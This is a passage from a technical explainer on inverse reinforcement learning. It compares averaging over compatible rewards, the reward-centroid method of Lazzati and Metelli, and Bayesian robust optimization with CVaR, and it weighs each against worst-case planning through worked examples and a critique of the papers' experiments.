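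A strength learned in one task may also be wrong in another. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues inferred a shared penalty for breaking the rules from drivers who turned left or right, then added it to a reward for going straight. The resulting policies broke the rules much more often than before. They think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size relative to the new reward.

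Choices made at a known cost are more informative. If the drinker keeps buying tea at a price of 0.1 when coffee and water are free, the reward for tea must be at least 0.1 higher than the reward for either alternative, measured in the same units as the price. The planner can then set β = 0.1 for this drinker, but still has to choose R in those units.

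## Averaging over the compatible rewards

Under a worst-case objective, a single unfavourable reward can determine a policy's rank. A planner can instead weight each compatible reward and choose the policy with the best average result.

### How much a trivial reward counts

A reward that is trivial in the target environment adds the same amount to every policy's average return, so it can't change the ranking whatever its weight. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tea drinker is indifferent. The average lead of always drinking tea over always drinking coffee shrinks by a tenth, but always drinking tea still has the higher average return.

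If the expert is exactly optimal, trivial rewards normally have no weight. They have far fewer dimensions than the feasible set, so they fill no volume in it, just as a line has no area. Lazzati and Metelli use a broader version of this argument in their paper on reward centroids. Rewards that make two or more policies optimal also fill no volume, because every tie is an extra equation the reward must satisfy. Any smooth weighting, meaning one that spreads its weight over volume, therefore gives them zero weight.

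Near-trivial rewards take up some of the feasible set's volume, but they have little effect on the average. In the tea example, if we draw both rewards uniformly between −1 and 1 and keep the draws in which tea is worth at least as much as coffee, the average rewards are 1/3 for tea and −1/3 for coffee. About 1 per cent of the kept draws put the two rewards within 0.01 of each other, and these draws contribute less than a ten-thousandth of the average gap.

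The volume argument can fail when the reward has a restricted form. Suppose the saver's reward depends only on being in or out of the scheme, and the saver switches every month. Switching is optimal from both states only if the two states have the same reward, so all compatible rewards are constant and averaging them gives no guidance either. Lazzati and Metelli use an example of this kind to show that a policy's compatible rewards can have zero volume.

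### Average regret and the mean reward

Let w(r) be the weights, scaled to add up to one, and let r̄ be the weighted mean of the rewards. The average regret of a policy π is

∫ w(r) [ max_{π'} J_r(π') − J_r(π) ] dr = constant − J_r̄(π)

The first term in the bracket does not depend on π, so its average is a constant. The second is linear in the reward, so its average is the return under the mean reward r̄. Minimising average regret is therefore the same as ordinary planning with r̄, and it avoids the hard search for the worst reward needed to minimise maximum regret.

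Maximising average return gives the same policy as maximising the average gain over any reference policy, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. In worst-case planning, the choice between them matters a great deal.

In the two-route example from Huang and colleagues, equal weights on w₁ and w₂ give an average return of 85 for the top route and 90 for the bottom one. A third route that earns 120 under w₁ and nothing under w₂ averages 60. The bottom route is still chosen when this third route is added, whereas adding it changed the choice under minimax regret.

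The weights matter, though, because the top route gains 10 under w₁ and loses 20 under w₂, so it has the higher average if w₁ has more than two thirds of the weight. The free scale also remains a problem, since tripling w₁ raises the averages to 185 and 180 and the planner switches to the top route.

### The reward centroid

A planner with no information about the weights might try to weight all compatible rewards equally. Because the feasible set is unbounded, the total weight would be infinite, so the planner has to choose a bounded part of the set. The mean reward over that part is its centroid.

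Lazzati and Metelli bound the values and advantages instead of the reward's entries. For an optimal expert, their set contains the rewards for which every optimal policy π satisfies

|V(s)| ≤ C₁k_π and |A(s,a)| ≤ C₂ for every state s and action a

where V and A are the values and advantages under π, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The factor k_π makes up for the fact that the same range of V and A fills different volumes of reward space for different policies. With S states and P_π for the transition probabilities under π, it is |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/S).

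The centroid follows from the formula for compatible rewards. V ranges evenly around zero, so the reward shaping averages to zero. The advantage is zero for the expert's action and averages −C₂/2 for an action the expert avoids. Rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0, respectively.

In a state the expert never visits, each of the A available actions is best under an equal share of the rewards, so each gets 1/A.

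| Model of the expert | Centroid reward, after rescaling | The tea drinker's centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for an avoided one, 1/A in unvisited states | Tea 1, coffee 0 |
| Soft-optimal | log π_E(a\|s) | Tea −0.22, coffee −1.61 |
| Boltzmann | log of π_E(a\|s) divided by the probability of the expert's most common action in s | Tea 0, coffee −1.39 |

The optimal drinker always takes tea, and the other two take it on 80 per cent of mornings. A Boltzmann expert also prefers better actions without always choosing the best, but values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state and that C₂ is large enough to allow for the expert's rarest actions.

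None of the formulas contains the transition probabilities, so a learner can estimate the centroid from recordings of the expert alone. For an optimal expert who takes one definite action in each state, the estimate is exactly right with probability at least 1−δ if the number of runs is at least

log(n/δ) / p_min

where n is the number of states the expert visits and p_min is the smallest probability that a run includes any one of them. Each run must have at least as many steps as there are states. With 100 visited states, δ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.05, about 140 runs are enough.

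For the other two models, the learner has to estimate probabilities, and halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs. The number also rises as the expert's rarest action becomes rarer. (The theorems state that it is proportional to 1/π_min, where π_min is a lower bound on the expert's action probabilities, but combining the lemmas in the proofs gives 1/π_min².)

### Is equal weight on a box neutral?

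In earlier work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that this weighting favours some policies before the learner has seen any demonstration.

Their example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the second state, where both actions keep it. There are four deterministic policies, and the box has a volume of 2⁴ = 16, so an equal split would give each policy a volume of 4.

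Consider the policy that takes the first action in both states, and let γ approach 1, so that only the long run matters. This policy is optimal when

r(s₁,a₁) ≥ r(s₂,a₁) ≥ r(s₂,a₂)

Three independent draws fall in this order with probability 1/6, which gives a volume of 16/6 = 8/3 instead of 4. Staying in the first state is optimal only if its reward exceeds the larger of the two rewards in the second, so the two policies that leave each have a volume of 16/3.

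This is a bias only if ignorance about the reward means treating all policies alike. Someone who doesn't know the reward could reasonably expect a state with more useful options to be worth visiting more often. Weighting all policies equally is a different assumption from weighting all rewards equally, and the demonstrations don't support either one.

According to the paper, the objection is weaker if the transition probabilities are also drawn uniformly at random, because the box then gives every definite policy the same volume on average. This does not hold for the other two models of the expert. The new weighting is neutral only in the demonstration environment. In the demonstration environment of one example, two actions leave the agent in the same state, and the weighting treats them equally. In the target environment, the second action leads permanently to another state. With C₁ = 1,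 C₂ = 2 and γ close to 1, staying is optimal there for only a third of the weight.

Giving the policies unequal weights would leave the centroid unchanged in the states the expert visited. In unvisited states, each action's reward would become the weighted share of the compatible policies that take it. (The printed formula counts the policies that do not take it, which conflicts with the value of 1/A for equal weights.)

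### What the centroid does in a new environment

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method in a 10 × 10 grid with five actions: four directional moves and staying put. In the target environment, each directional move took the agent the opposite way. They also blocked part of the grid in some tests. The learner knew the expert's exact policy in every state the expert visited.

In the main test with an optimal expert, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The centroid policy closely resembled a policy built to match the expert's occupancy as nearly as the new dynamics allowed. Under both policies, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares where the expert had taken them. The occupancy-matching policy gave more weight to squares where the expert had spent more time, while the centroid policy weighted all visited squares equally.

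With a soft-optimal expert and an obstacle in the way, the occupancy-matching policy went around the obstacle even at γ = 0.9. The centroid policy went to nearer squares instead, and went around the obstacle only when γ was 0.99.

They also planned with one randomly chosen reward, and the resulting behaviour looked unrelated to the expert's. This reward may not have been compatible, because the sampling, as the paper describes it, could give some actions the expert avoided a higher value than the expert's own. None of the tests measured return or regret under a true reward. The tests show what kind of behaviour the centroid produces, but not that it serves the expert better.

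If an optimal expert visits every state and there are no extra constraints, the centroid policy copies the expert under any dynamics. The expert's action has a reward of 1 in every state and every other action has a reward of 0, so it doesn't matter where an action leads. If the expert is Boltzmann instead, the centroid policy copies its most common action.

Suppose the expert in the savings scheme switches every month. After automatic enrolment begins, the centroid policy still joins and leaves. Its regret is 47.4 under the earlier rewards of 0, −9, 1 and 10, and zero under their negatives. The two sets of rewards cancel in the average, which leaves only a preference for repeating the expert's actions.

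The method can depart from the expert's behavior when the expert hasn't visited some states. Suppose the walker who always takes the left path to the lake has two ways of standing still at the end and always uses the same one. In the target environment, the left path leads to the car park. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 under the centroid and going right is worth 9, so the planner goes right to the lake. If γ were below 2/3, it would go left. Worst-case planning with a margin chose a coin toss here.

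Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine had already considered the reward log π_E and found that it can lead to errors in new environments. They defend it on the grounds that it minimises average error when no further assumptions are available. The method also needs a finite list of states and actions.

### Weighing the average against the worst tail

An intermediate approach is to average only over the rewards under which a policy does worst. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, by Brown, Niekum and Petrik, combines this with the ordinary average:

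maximise over π the value of λ E[ψ(π,r)] + (1−λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π,r)]

Here ψ is either the policy's return or its gain over the expert, and r is a reward drawn from a probability distribution. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1−α of that distribution, which is the worst 5 per cent when α = 0.95. The planner chooses λ between 0 and 1, and a lower λ gives more weight to CVaR.

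The table applies this to the tea example with γ = 0.9, using the uniform draws in which tea is worth at least as much as coffee.

| Rewards included | Average return, always tea | Average return, always coffee |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 | −3.3 |
| Worst 5 per cent for the policy | −7.0 | −9.7 |
| Worst 0.1 per cent for the policy | −9.6 | −10.0 |
| The single worst | −10 | −10 |

Tea wins for any positive share, but its lead shrinks to zero as the share does. Trivial rewards can cause a tie before the share reaches zero if the planner gives them positive probability. If there is a 5 per cent chance that every drink has a reward of −1, that reward makes up the worst 5 per cent for every policy, so all policies tie there. Any λ above zero then breaks the tie by bringing in the ordinary average.

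The distribution may come from earlier tasks or from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a set of weights on rewards chosen before seeing the demonstrations, and forms a posterior by raising the weights of rewards that predict the expert's actions well. Brown and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, under which a drinker indifferent between tea and another drink would choose tea ten mornings in a row with probability 1/1,024. Repeated demonstrations can therefore make trivial rewards improbable.

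For a finite sample of rewards and known dynamics, the whole problem is a linear program. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes to solve on a laptop. This excludes the time needed to obtain the posterior, which requires solving a planning problem for each proposed reward.

The first experiment has no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each the planner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this risk grows with age. The planner used 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99. With λ = 1 it never replaced anything. With λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved returns in the tail.

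The second experiment is the grid with red and white squares, where the version based on gain over the expert avoids red when λ is small. The version based on return takes a shortcut through one red square even at λ = 0. Its worst 5 per cent includes rewards that penalise white squares and penalise red ones only slightly more, so a long detour over white also gets a low return. The expert walked on white, so subtracting the expert's return removes much of that shared penalty. This subtraction therefore still affects behaviour when the planner uses a tail of the rewards instead of the single worst one.

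Both versions performed better, on average and in the tail, than a maximum-entropy method and LPAL, a worst-case method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. But Brown and colleagues measured performance on the same posterior that their method had optimised, with no separate true reward. They also changed LPAL to allow feature weights of either sign, so the worst case could include rewards that contradict the demonstration, which could push LPAL towards matching the expert's feature totals.

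*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the objective but replaces the linear program with gradual changes to the policy. This extends the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown dynamics.

### The worst-case planner's reply

Like worst-case planning, averaging depends on information that the demonstrations don't contain. The planner has to choose a bounded set of rewards and the weights within it, and more data may never correct a bad choice. If the expert is exactly optimal and always takes tea, every reward that strictly favours tea predicts this equally well, so the relative weights of these rewards are the same after a thousand mornings as after the first. A Boltzmann expert reveals the advantages of the actions but not the value function V, so the prior still determines the average effect of a change in dynamics.

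Lazzati and Metelli call the weighting over their set of rewards a mathematical tool for choosing a policy. They do not assume that the true reward is drawn at random according to these weights, so the average regret under them does not predict what the expert will lose.

Averaging also gives no reason to hedge. If tea is unavailable, the centroid gives coffee and water the same reward, so always drinking coffee scores as well as tossing a coin to choose between them, even though the coin toss halves the worst-case regret.

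A low average limits how much weight can fall on large losses. Since regret is never negative, a policy with an average regret of 1 can have a regret of 10 or more on at most a tenth of the weight. But the true reward may be in that tenth, or the planner may have given it far too little weight. The tail objective has the same weakness, and Brown and colleagues state that their method "does not guarantee safety". It protects against uncertainty in the learned distribution, but that distribution may be wrong.
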